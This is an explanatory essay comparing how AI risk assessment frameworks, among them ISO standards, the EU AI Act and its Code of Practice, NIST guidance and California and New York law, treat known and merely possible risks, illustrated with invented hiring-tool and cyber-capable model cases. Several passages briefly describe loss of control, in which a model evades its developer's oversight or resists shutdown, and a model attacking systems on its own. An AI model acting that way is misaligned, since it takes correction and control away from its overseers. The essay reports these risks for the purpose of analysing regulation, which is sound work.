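# Risk assessment methods for AI systems: how existing frameworks handle known and possible risks

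## What a risk assessment is, and what makes a risk known or only possible

A risk assessment is a structured attempt to work out what harm a product or activity could do, how likely that harm is, how large it would be, and whether the people responsible should accept it. Engineers and insurers have long used such assessments, and developers, buyers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) now use them for AI systems. They have to consider very different harms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) mentions both biased outputs that deepen inequality and help with sophisticated attacks on computer networks. An assessor can count recorded cases of biased outputs, but there are no records of the worst network attacks that people describe, only arguments that such attacks could happen.

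Two hypothetical cases show the difference between known and possible risks. In the first, an employer uses an AI tool that passes some job applications to a recruiter and rejects the rest. In the second, a developer is about to release a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of tasks, and the model is good at writing code for breaking into computer networks.

### The basic terms

A hazard is a property, condition or ability that could lead to harm. In the developer's case, the hazard is the model's skill at writing attack code, which is not yet a risk. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) stress this distinction in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* because published AI risk estimates largely stop at measuring what a model can do. The researchers treat a capability score as an input to a risk estimate.

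An event is a change in circumstances, such as a criminal running the code against a hospital's network. Harm is the damage that results, and severity is how bad it is. Probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain).

The standard definition of harm is narrower than most AI assessors need. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, is guidance from two international standards bodies for people who write safety standards. It limits harm to injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A strict reading excludes the case of a qualified woman whom the hiring tool rejects because of her sex, since she isn't injured and loses no property. Ziosi and colleagues read the guide as also covering harm to society. An assessor of the hiring tool has to do the same, or the assessment will omit the tool's main risk from the start.

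Risk is the probability that a harm occurs, taken together with its severity. ISO/IEC make the probability depend on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Suppose (all these numbers are invented) that the employer runs half of its applications through the tool, that the tool wrongly rejects 8% of the qualified women and 5% of the qualified men it processes, and that recruiters catch a quarter of those mistakes. Each figure applies only to the people left over from the step before, so the figures multiply:

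- for a qualified woman, 0.5 × 0.08 × 0.75 = 0.03, or 30 in every thousand;
- for a qualified man, 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.75 ≈ 0.019, or about 19 in every thousand.

The gap of roughly 11 per thousand is the unequal part of the harm. The employer can check it by having recruiters reread a sample of rejected applications.

Many analysts multiply probability by severity to get an expected harm, such as an expected number of deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this use of "risk" entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 and is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines. A single number makes risks easy to rank, but it loses information. The certain loss of 100 lives and a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing a million both come to 100 expected deaths, but few people would treat them alike. Touzet and colleagues return to a 1981 proposal by Kaplan and Garrick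 to keep a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences separate. For a harm without precedent, an assessor may be able to describe only the scenario in any detail.

### Two definitions of risk

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard better known as ISO 31000, defines risk differently from Guide 51, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation from what the organisation expected, including a good one, such as the hiring tool saving more money than planned.

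Touzet and colleagues report that many experts reject this inclusion of good outcomes. They also object that ISO 31000 is concerned with the risks an organisation faces, whereas advanced AI can harm people far outside the developer's organisation. Ziosi and colleagues take the order of the steps from ISO 31000 but give Guide 51 priority on content, because Guide 51 is about protecting people.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), a vocabulary identical to the international standard ISO 31073, ties objectives to the needs and expectations of all relevant interested parties. An interested party can be anyone a decision affects, such as a rejected job applicant. This narrows the contrast with Guide 51, under which the assessor starts from the person harmed. But the organisation still chooses the objectives, so an employer could list only lawsuits and bad press as the risks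 of its hiring tool.

The Bureau of Indian Standards vocabulary is better suited to harms without precedent than ISO/IEC Guide 51, because it treats uncertainty, a "deficiency of information", as the root source of risk. Guide 51 describes "safe" as being protected from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm", so a product could be safe in that sense and still carry a small chance of disaster. Guide 51's definition of risk does cover that chance, because it can combine a low probability with an enormous severity, but it doesn't help an assessor with a hazard that nobody has recognised.

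### Identify, analyse, evaluate

ISO divides a risk assessment into risk identification, risk analysis and risk evaluation, in that order. Before the assessment begins, the organisation sets the scope, context and criteria for judging risks. Afterwards, the organisation treats the risks it will not accept. It monitors throughout the process.

Identification means finding, recognising and describing risks. The Bureau of Indian Standards vocabulary allows historical data here, but also theoretical analysis and expert opinion, so an assessor may list a harm that has never happened. Analysis means understanding the nature of each risk and determining its level, which combines consequences with likelihood. Evaluation means comparing that level with the criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The employer would identify unequal rejection, estimate the gap of 11 per thousand, and compare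 it with whatever gap it had decided beforehand to tolerate. If the gap is too large, Guide 51 has the employer reduce the risk and go round again. (Guide 51 also counts the identification of hazards as part of "risk analysis", so the phrase covers more work there than in ISO 31000.)

Risk evaluation depends on the likelihood estimated during risk analysis. ISO allows that likelihood to be objective or subjective, and to be expressed in words or numbers. One procedure could not cover both the hiring tool and the network model without this flexibility, but the flexibility also makes very different estimates look alike. A table of risks would show the same 3% whether it came from ten thousand personnel files or from one expert's hunch.

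### Chance, ignorance and Knight's distinction

Statisticians call uncertainty aleatory when an outcome varies by chance, and epistemic when people lack knowledge that somebody could in principle obtain. An example in the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) shows the difference. An urn holds three red balls for every black one. Someone who knows the proportion puts the chance of drawing red at 75%. Someone who knows only that both colours are present would have to bet as if the chance were 50%. Counting the balls would correct that estimate to 75%, but the next draw would still be a matter of chance.

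With the hiring tool, chance decides who applies in March. Uncertainty about whether the tool marks people down for career breaks comes from a lack of knowledge, and the employer could resolve it by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the break. Touzet and colleagues judge the uncertainty about advanced AI to be largely epistemic. They cite the lack of historical data, gaps in risk analysis and outside researchers' lack of access to the models' internals. They add that developers produce these models by automated optimisation on data and have no complete blueprint of how the models work. Testing will resolve some of this uncertainty, but Touzet and colleagues expect much of it to last as long as developers build models this way.

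Knight made a further distinction, which economists still call by his name. He used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation (as with dice) or from statistics (as with house fires). He used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can form such a group because the situation is too close to unique, such as a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. Decision theorists make a similar distinction. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* describes a decision "under risk" as one where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known. An unprecedented AI catastrophe is not a risk in this sense, but AI assessors use the word in the wider sense of Guide 51.

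The forum essay *Risk and uncertainty* quotes the philosopher Dominic Roser, who argues against the view that uncertainty means having no probabilities. Knight himself was less strict about the distinction between risk and uncertainty than his reputation suggests. He held that there are "all gradations" between a uniform group of instances and a wholly unique judgment, and that neither extreme occurs in practice. He also granted that a person facing a single decision turns an opinion into a ratio and acts on it as on any other probability, but he denied that the ratio had an objective basis.

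Treating probability as a degree of belief is workable for AI. A developer has to decide whether to release a system even when good statistics don't exist, so an assessor who believes an unprecedented attack has a 1% chance of happening may as well write that down. The assessor should label the figure as a degree of belief, because no one can check it by counting past attacks.

### Four grades of evidence

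The gradations are continuous, so any division is partly a convenience. Four grades are enough to separate the kinds of probability an assessor can honestly offer.

| Grade | Evidence that places a risk there | Probability it allows | Example from the invented cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | The harm has occurred and someone has recorded it | A counted frequency, at least a rough one | The hiring tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men |
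| Reasonably foreseeable | Available evidence would lead a careful assessor to expect the harm, even if it has not yet occurred in this system | A frequency from similar cases, adjusted by judgment | Criminals use the new model for ordinary break-ins |
| Possible | There is a coherent path to harm, but little or no direct evidence that anything would complete it | A degree of belief | One hiring tool shuts people out of a whole occupation; an AI-aided attack leaves a region without power for weeks |
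| Unknown | None, because the assessor has not thought of it | None for the particular risk | No example is available in advance |

Assessing even a known risk requires judgment. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight repeats a statistician's warning about American soldiers in the Philippines, whose death rate was lower than that of the general population at home. The difference arose because the general population included the old and the very young, not because the islands were healthier. The hiring tool's overall error rate could likewise be misleading if it were acceptable but the rate for women over fifty were very high. Expecting past proportions to hold in future also requires judgment, however much past data is available.

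Guide 51 applies the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" to misuse, meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that follows from "readily predictable human behaviour". AI law has since adopted the phrase. An unreleased model has no misuse record, but if criminals have used earlier models to break into computer systems, it is easy to predict that they will try this one. Fire insurers, as Knight described them, start from the loss rate for a class of buildings and then adjust it for each building. The developer can likewise start from misuse rates for earlier models and adjust upwards if the new one writes better attack code.

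Possible risks are harder to assess, and they arise in ordinary systems too. If most employers in an occupation bought the same hiring tool, a person whom it wrongly rejected once might be rejected everywhere, for years. With the network model, a small group without much expertise might attack several power companies at once and leave a region without power for weeks. Both scenarios are coherent, but the assessor has no record of either happening in full. There may still be evidence about single steps. For example, a laboratory test can show that the model writes working attack code, but not whether anyone would put together the rest of the attack. This category fits well with Townsend and colleagues' (2024) reading of Knight, in which statistical uncertainty concerns what is actual, and true uncertainty concerns what is possible or impossible.

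Critics call such risks speculative, which is a fair description of the evidence. But thin evidence does not show that the harm is improbable, since the probability could be high or low.

An assessor can say very little about unknown risks. In the Bureau of Indian Standards vocabulary, residual risk, the risk left after safeguards are in place, can include unidentified risk. Knight put in a separate category occurrences so unexpected by anyone that they hardly count as errors of judgment. Nobody can assign a probability to a risk they haven't identified. At most, an assessor can leave a margin for such risks, perhaps based on how often earlier assessments of similar systems missed something.

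### Grade, size and change

A grade describes the evidence for a risk, not the size of the harm. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US standards agency, likewise lists probability and impact as separate characteristics of AI risks, each of which can be high or low. Many risks don't fit the pattern, common in debates about AI and in the examples of the hiring tool and the network model, of small known harms and vast speculative ones. Pandemics are a known risk and have killed millions. Shutting out applicants is only a possible risk, and in a trade with five workshops it might affect a dozen people (an invented figure), far fewer than a national retailer could wrongly reject using a tool with documented bias.

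A risk's grade can also change. An unknown risk becomes a possible one as soon as somebody writes down a coherent path to it. Before release, criminal use of the model for break-ins is reasonably foreseeable. After the first recorded cases it is known, and after a few hundred the developer can calculate a rate. Knight observed that tabulating instances turns an estimate into a statistical probability. A test can raise a risk's grade without anyone being harmed.

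A risk can also move from known back to reasonably foreseeable, though this gets less attention. If the vendor retrains the hiring tool on new data, the employer's records describe only the old version, and unequal rejection is no longer a known risk but a reasonably foreseeable one until the employer counts again. NIST warns that the data behind AI systems can change over time, sometimes significantly and unexpectedly, in ways that affect how the systems work. Counted frequencies for AI systems therefore go out of date faster than those for house fires.

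An assessor can count how often blackouts lasting weeks occur only after several have happened. To estimate a probability before then, the assessor has to combine tests of the separate steps with judgment about the rest.

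## What the main frameworks require an assessor to consider

Each law or standard has its own rule for which harms an assessor considers, and the rules differ most over possible risks. The European Union's AI Act requires the vendor of a hiring tool to consider harms that a careful person would foresee. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to consider four kinds of large-scale harm, even when there is little evidence for them. California's law covers only catastrophes above a stated number of casualties or dollars in damage.

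### The AI Act and the hiring tool

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, entered into force in August 2024, though many of its duties start later. Its definition of risk, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, matches Guide 51's. But the Act requires a vendor to consider fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so the assessment covers unequal rejection without needing a broader reading of "harm".

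*Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* identifies a difficulty with this: "risk" implies a quantity, while fundamental rights bring in a qualitative perspective. In the invented example, the gap of about 11 wrongful rejections per thousand is a frequency. It doesn't measure how bad each rejection is, or how many rejections would equal one serious injury.

The hiring tool is high-risk under the Act. Annex III, in the copy kept by the Future of Life Institute, lists systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications". The European Commission's *Employment* gives automated job matching and ranking tools as an example. A vendor may argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, but must document that assessment and register the system. That argument would be hard to make for a tool that rejects applicants.

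Article 9 puts the risk assessment on the provider, here the vendor that develops the tool. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, contains four steps:

1. Identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights in the system's intended use.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse.
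3. Evaluate other risks that come to light in data gathered after the system goes on sale.
4. Adopt measures against the known and reasonably foreseeable risks.

Read literally, the duty to adopt measures covers only risks from intended use, so a vendor could evaluate misuse and then do nothing about it. A later paragraph of the article closes most of that gap by requiring the vendor to eliminate or reduce, as far as technically feasible, all the risks it has identified and evaluated.

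For the hiring tool, the vendor would begin with unequal rejection, a known risk. Before sale, the vendor must test the tool against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance. If it allowed a gap of 5 wrongful rejections per thousand between qualified women and qualified men (an invented limit), the tool would fail, because the gap in the example was about 11. The vendor would then have to change the tool.

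The vendor must also evaluate predictable misuse by employers. In the example, recruiters caught a quarter of the tool's mistakes, but an employer might stop that check to save money. On the same invented figures, the tool would then wrongly reject 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04 of qualified women, or 40 per thousand, against 25 per thousand qualified men. The gap would grow from 11 to 15 per thousand.

In the same example, most employers in an occupation might buy the same tool and all reject the same people. The case for including this possible risk in the assessment is much weaker. The vendor could argue that nobody has fully documented the harm and that it is not reasonably foreseeable. The Act defines foreseeable misuse but does not say how much evidence makes a risk foreseeable.

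Even if a regulator rejected that argument, the vendor could point out that Article 9 concerns only risks it can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information, and that no vendor controls how many employers buy its product. A regulator could reply, with some justification, that the vendor might vary the cut-offs between customers or warn them about the problem. But the limit in Article 9 still encourages vendors to leave out harms that many systems cause together, since each vendor can say it could not have prevented them alone.

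The duty to evaluate risks found in later data could bring the occupation-wide harm back into the assessment, but only if the vendor has the data to detect it. The vendor can check whether the same people keep failing if every employer sends its applications through the vendor's servers, but no single party can see that pattern when employers run their own copies.

The European Commission's *Article 27* separately requires some employers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems. The Commission's *Recital 96* lists education, healthcare, social services and housing as areas in which a private company may be providing a public service. A city council would have to do this assessment before using the hiring tool, but a supermarket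 chain would not.

The council's assessment would describe how and for how long the council will use the tool, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, who oversees the tool, and what happens if the harm occurs. Article 27 doesn't require a probability. It also isn't limited to risks that the vendor can reduce, so a careful council could record the danger of occupation-wide exclusion even where the vendor had left it out. The council has to send its results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale.

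None of this applies to the hiring tool yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties because standards and national authorities were late. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, including hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

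The postponement can have effects that last longer than the delay itself, because the Act mostly exempts older systems. If a vendor puts the tool on the market before 2 December 2027, Article 9 applies only once the vendor makes a significant change to the design. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. A private employer could therefore use the tool for many years without anyone carrying out an Article 9 assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

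The same regulation makes known risks easier to measure. To check whether a tool rejects disabled applicants more often than others, an employer needs data on disability, which EU law normally restricts. A new Article 4a lets both employers and vendors process such data to detect and correct bias, if other data won't suffice and they meet strict conditions on security and deletion. The article states that it does not require employers to look for bias.

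### The Code of Practice and the network model

The network model has no single intended use, so Annex III of the EU AI Act doesn't cover it. The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs of the groups that drafted the code say they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warn that hundreds of models might pass this limit within a few years. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025 and enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

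The Act requires these developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but gives little detail on how. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) supplies that detail in its chapter on safety and security. The Code is voluntary, and developers may show that they comply with the Act in other ways. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support for the Code, while Meta had said it would not sign.

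Signing the Code does not give a company a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators would assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. CSET had written that signatories would enjoy this presumption, but the European Union has since stated in a recital that such codes do not grant it. Samwald and colleagues themselves deny that adherence is conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and a developer may rely on an adequate code to argue that it complies.

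The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, and that can spread at scale. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. The word "foreseeable" limits this part of the Act too.

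Measure 2.1 of the Code requires the developer to identify systemic risks in two ways, one of which is an open search. For this search, the developer lists risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Samwald and colleagues give examples such as major accidents, discrimination, concentration of power and damage to non-human welfare. The developer draws on forecasts, expert interviews, incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models. It then removes every risk that doesn't meet the definition of systemic.

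The other part of Measure 2.1 is a fixed list of four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale sophisticated attacks on computer systems;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

The developer must treat these four risks as identified from the outset. It cannot exclude loss of control just because its own model has never shown any sign of it, or a nuclear attack just because no AI system has ever contributed to one. Among the frameworks compared here, this is the strongest provision for possible risks, because weak evidence does not excuse the developer from assessing these four. The drawback is that any catastrophe not chosen for the list, however plausible, is considered only if the open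 search identifies it.

For each identified risk, Measure 2.2 requires risk scenarios, which are sequences of events leading from a hazard to a harm. The Code requires only that their number and level of detail be "appropriate". A developer could satisfy this wording with one vague paragraph on power cuts or with forty detailed attack plans. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, would have to decide whether the paragraph was enough.

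Measure 3.4 then requires the developer to estimate probability and severity, which it may do in words, numbers or a mixture. For example, it could rate a regional blackout as "moderate", place it in a table as unlikely with high impact, or write "0.1 to 1% × €1 billion to €10 billion" (invented figures). All three formats would be acceptable if the method behind them is "at least state-of-the-art".

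As under ISO 31000, this freedom means that two developers could both write "unlikely" when one has a 1 in 10 chance in mind and the other 1 in 10,000. Measure 3.4 also doesn't require a time period for the probability, although a 1% chance per month is a much higher risk than a 1% chance per decade.

The fixed list requires the developer of the network model to consider a small group attacking several power companies at once. Samwald and colleagues name attacks on critical infrastructure, and they count a model that significantly lowers the barriers for attackers as a source of that risk. The developer would have to write the scenario down, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe such an attack would be, although none has ever happened.

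The Code is less likely to require an assessment of ordinary crime. Suppose thieves use the model to break into the computers of dentists and plumbers, one small firm at a time. The fixed list doesn't clearly cover these break-ins because they aren't large-scale, sophisticated attacks. In the open search, the developer can argue that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models because older ones already help with such break-ins. The Code could therefore require the developer to assess a blackout that has never occurred, but not thefts that are likely to occur every week.

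Some possible risks are also left out of the assessment. Suppose that thousands of companies use the model to write their software, and it puts the same hidden flaw into all of it. A criminal who found the flaw could attack all of them. This risk doesn't fit well under "cyber offence", because the model introduces the flaw by accident and the attacker doesn't need its help. Less capable models also write flawed software, which gives the developer a reason to remove the risk from the open list. A cautious developer would keep it, because "at scale" describes the spread of one model through the economy.

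The Code involves more outside scrutiny than Article 9. Developers report to the AI Office and must generally let independent evaluators test the model. One exception is a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as the reference without going through the Code's full assessment, if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The main evidence that the older model is safe may then be that nothing has gone badly wrong so far. CSET points out that developers also decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable.

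### Voluntary frameworks from NIST and ISO

NIST's framework can cover almost any risk, because it is voluntary and the organisation chooses which risks to consider. Its four core functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Under "map", the organisation records the likelihood and size of each impact it has identified, based on evidence such as past uses of similar systems and public incident reports.

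The framework directly addresses risks that nobody can measure. According to its introduction, an inability to measure a risk does not show that the risk is high or low. Under "measure", the organisation documents the risks that it cannot or will not measure, so that they stay on the list. Under "manage", it follows procedures for responding to a previously unknown risk once someone has identified it. This is sensible advice when the evidence allows no estimate, but the response to an unknown risk begins only after the risk is identified, which might be too late for a regional blackout.

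The agency took a narrower approach in its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a companion document for systems that produce text, images and code. The profile covers risks for which evidence already existed at the time of writing, including help with weapons and cyberattacks, and leaves aside speculative risks from more advanced future systems. A developer who used only the profile would assess the network model's ability to write attack code, but the profile would not prompt them to consider loss of control over a later version.

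NIST says it is revising the main framework. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The current text lists fairness, with harmful bias managed, as a characteristic of a trustworthy system. If the revision weakened that passage, an employer following the framework would have less guidance on the hiring tool's best-documented risk.

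Two international standards are similarly broad. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023), which offers only guidance, applies the steps of ISO 31000 to AI and adds lists of objectives and sources of risk. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and an independent body can certify that the organisation meets them. The organisation must assess the consequences of each risk for itself, individuals and societies and, where applicable, the risk's "realistic likelihood".

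The word "realistic" could lead an employer to dismiss a possible risk, such as occupation-wide exclusion, without assessing it further. The standard also requires a separate assessment of the system's impact on individuals, groups and societies, under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, which gives the employer a second chance to consider that risk. A certificate shows that the employer has a process for making such judgments, but not that the judgments are right.

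### Assessments for public decisions and human rights

Canada's federal government scores its systems with a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. It applies when a federal department automates all or part of an administrative decision, such as who gets a benefit or a permit. Officials answer questions about the project, the algorithm, the data, the people affected, and how long and how reversible the effects would be. The answers earn points, and the total places the system at one of four levels:

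- level I, up to 25% of the possible points;
- level II, 26 to 50%;
- level III, 51 to 75%;
- level IV, above 75%.

Higher levels carry stricter requirements, such as review by outside experts and more human involvement in the decision. Safeguards are scored separately, and a department that earns at least 80% of the available safeguard points may deduct 15% from its impact score. A hypothetical system with an impact score of 58% would then fall from level III to level II.

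The questionnaire includes no estimate of probability. This makes it quick to complete, and two officials who know the same facts should arrive at nearly the same score. However, the assessment can't distinguish a harm that happens daily from one that may never happen. The score also reflects only harms chosen in advance, so an official who thinks of a new one can't record it anywhere that would change the score.

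The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted HUDERIA through its committee on AI in November 2024. HUDERIA is a non-binding method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. An assessor studies the context, consults the people the system may affect, and judges each possible impact by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. The assessor then draws up a plan to reduce the impacts.

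HUDERIA is well suited to assessing the occupation-wide harm. Its scope criterion covers how many people the harm would reach, and its reversibility criterion covers whether a rejected person could recover. Unlike Article 9, it isn't limited to risks that a vendor can fix. Consultation also helps, because job seekers may know before any employer does that the same software is rejecting them everywhere. But the ratings depend on judgment, so two careful assessors could easily disagree.

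### California, New York and China

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, which the law defines as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk".

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or engaging without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a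 person did it.

These limits exclude a good deal of harm. If the network model attacked a hospital on its own and 12 patients died (an invented figure), the incident would fall below the limit. Twenty such attacks in a year would kill 240 people, but the developer would still have no duty to treat them as a catastrophic risk, because the law counts each incident separately.

The condition about human oversight also affects the blackout scenario. The attack is on the list if the attackers tell the model to bring down the power grid and leave it to work alone, but probably not if they approve every step. The blackout would be just as bad either way, and a small group with little expertise may well need to approve every step. The EU's Code doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

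New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the harm threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

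Both states' laws set a numerical threshold for severity but not for probability. They also contain no rule for weighing a small probability against a large loss, so a developer must decide for itself whether a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 10,000 people is "foreseeable and material".

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025, covers a much wider range of risks. It includes risks inherent in the technology, risks from its application, and wider social risks that follow from its use. The hiring tool's bias and the network model's attack code both fall within its scope, as does the possibility that AI systems escape human control. The framework grades risk by a system's setting, its capability and how widely people use it. It is guidance and carries no penalties of its own, although Chinese regulators can turn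 parts of it into binding rules.

### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Object assessed | Risks admitted | Probability and severity | Horizon | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | One high-risk system | Known and reasonably foreseeable, if design or information can reduce them | Free format; tests against limits set beforehand | Whole life of the system; no period for the probability | The vendor, then national authorities |
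| AI Act, Article 27 | One use of a high-risk system | Specific harms to the groups likely to be affected | No format required | Intended period of use | The user, who notifies a national authority |
| EU Code of Practice | One general-purpose model, in all its versions | Four fixed risks, plus others that meet the definition of systemic | Words, numbers or a mixture | Whole life of the model; no period for the probability | AI Office and, with exceptions, independent evaluators |
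| NIST framework | Any AI system | Whatever the organisation identifies, with procedures for unknown risks | Likelihood and size, in words or numbers | None fixed | No outside check required |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Risks to the organisation, individuals and societies | Consequences and "realistic likelihood" | Repeated at planned intervals | Certification body, if the organisation wants a certificate |
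| Canada's questionnaire | An automated federal decision | Harms that the questions cover | Points; no probability | None fixed; duration of effects earns points | The department, with expert review at higher levels |
| HUDERIA | One system in its context | Harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Scale, scope, reversibility and probability | Repeated over the system's life | Left to each state |
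| California and New York | A frontier model | Foreseeable and material catastrophes of listed kinds | Fixed minimum severity; no figure for probability | A single incident; no period | State authorities; no approval before release |
| China's framework 2.0 | AI technology and its uses | Technical, application and wider social risks | Grades based on setting, capability and scale | None fixed | No check of its own |

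Most of the frameworks call for regular review, and the Code also calls for developers to estimate when future models will become more dangerous. But even when an assessment continues for as long as a system is in use, none of the frameworks requires the assessor to state the period each probability covers, for example by writing "1% per year" instead of "1%".

Most checking starts with the organisation that wants to sell or use the system. Under Annex III, only systems that recognise or categorise people by their biometric data can need outside approval before sale, so the vendor of the hiring tool would assess its own product. Self-assessment is tolerable for unequal rejection because a regulator can later count the rejections. For a regional blackout, the regulator has no record to count and must judge the developer's reasoning, which the developer must have written down in enough detail.

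A developer that sells the network model in Europe, California and New York would probably build its assessment around the Code, because the Code covers a blackout whether or not a human supervises the attack. The assessment might still leave out the thefts from small firms, since they fall below the American limits, the Code doesn't clearly include them, and Article 9 doesn't apply because the model isn't a high-risk system. The NIST and ISO frameworks cover these thefts, but both frameworks are voluntary.

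## Finding the risks, including those with no precedent

Under any framework, someone has to list the risks. Even Measure 2.1 of the EU's Code, which fixes four risks in advance, leaves the rest to the developer. Assessors can start from harms others have recorded, but they need different methods to look for harms nobody has seen.

### Records of past harm

Two public databases collect reports of harm involving AI. Anyone can send a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database, and editors group reports about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to scan the world's news and sort relevant articles into events. The monitor also covers events that have not yet caused harm but plausibly could.

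The employer can search both databases for other screening tools that treated applicants unfairly, and the developer can search for break-ins in which criminals used earlier models. Such a search shows what kinds of harm have happened, but not how often. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention instead of the most probable or most severe ones.

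This is a serious problem for the hiring tool because a rejected applicant rarely knows that software made the decision, and she can't see which men got through. Suppose, using invented numbers, that screening tools wrongly reject 100,000 people in a year, 500 of them suspect the software, 20 complain in public, and newspapers write about 2. The databases would contain 2 incidents. If newspapers covered 8 of 20 complaints the next year, the number of recorded incidents would quadruple with no change in the harm.

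Break-ins go unreported for other reasons. A company may keep quiet about an attack to protect its reputation, and investigators often can't tell whether the attacker used an AI model. In both cases, a list of incidents also doesn't include the number of uses, so the assessor can't tell whether two incidents happened in ten thousand uses, which would be alarming, or in ten billion, which would not.

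The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) catalogues published descriptions of risks, not events that have happened. Its compilers searched for existing classifications of AI risk and copied out the risks in them. The first version, in 2024, had 777 entries from 43 documents. The compilers label each entry by cause (whether a person or an AI system acts, whether the act is deliberate, and whether it happens before or after release) and by subject, in seven domains that include discrimination, misuse and socioeconomic harm.

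An assessor can use the seven domains as a checklist. The employer would think of discrimination anyway, but the socioeconomic domain might lead it to consider that one tool could shut people out of a whole occupation. The number of entries on a subject reflects how often authors have written about it and is poor evidence of how likely the harm is. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Koessler and Schuett recommended such classifications in 2023 to reduce blind spots, but warned that they can give a misleading sense of completeness.

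### Looking for harms that nobody has recorded

Engineers in other industries have long had methods for finding harms before they happen. Ziosi and colleagues note that these methods suit bounded systems that behave predictably, and that they work less well for general-purpose models. How much less well they work depends on what each method takes as its starting point.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) looks for ways a system could depart from what its designers intended. A team takes one parameter, such as the pressure in a pipe, and combines it with guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less". For the hiring tool, the parameter could be the amount of work history the tool reads, and "less" would lead the team to ask what happens if it reads only the first page of a CV. The tool would then miss some of the experience of people who have had many short jobs. If more of those people are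 women, the team has found a possible cause of unequal rejection. The method works much less well for the network model, which has no single intended use and therefore no normal state to compare departures against.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system. The team lists the ways each part can fail, with the causes, the effects and any existing controls (measures that reduce the risk). For example, the part of the hiring tool that extracts dates from CVs might misread an unusual format and turn five years of experience into five months. The control might be to compare the extracted dates with those the applicant typed into a form.

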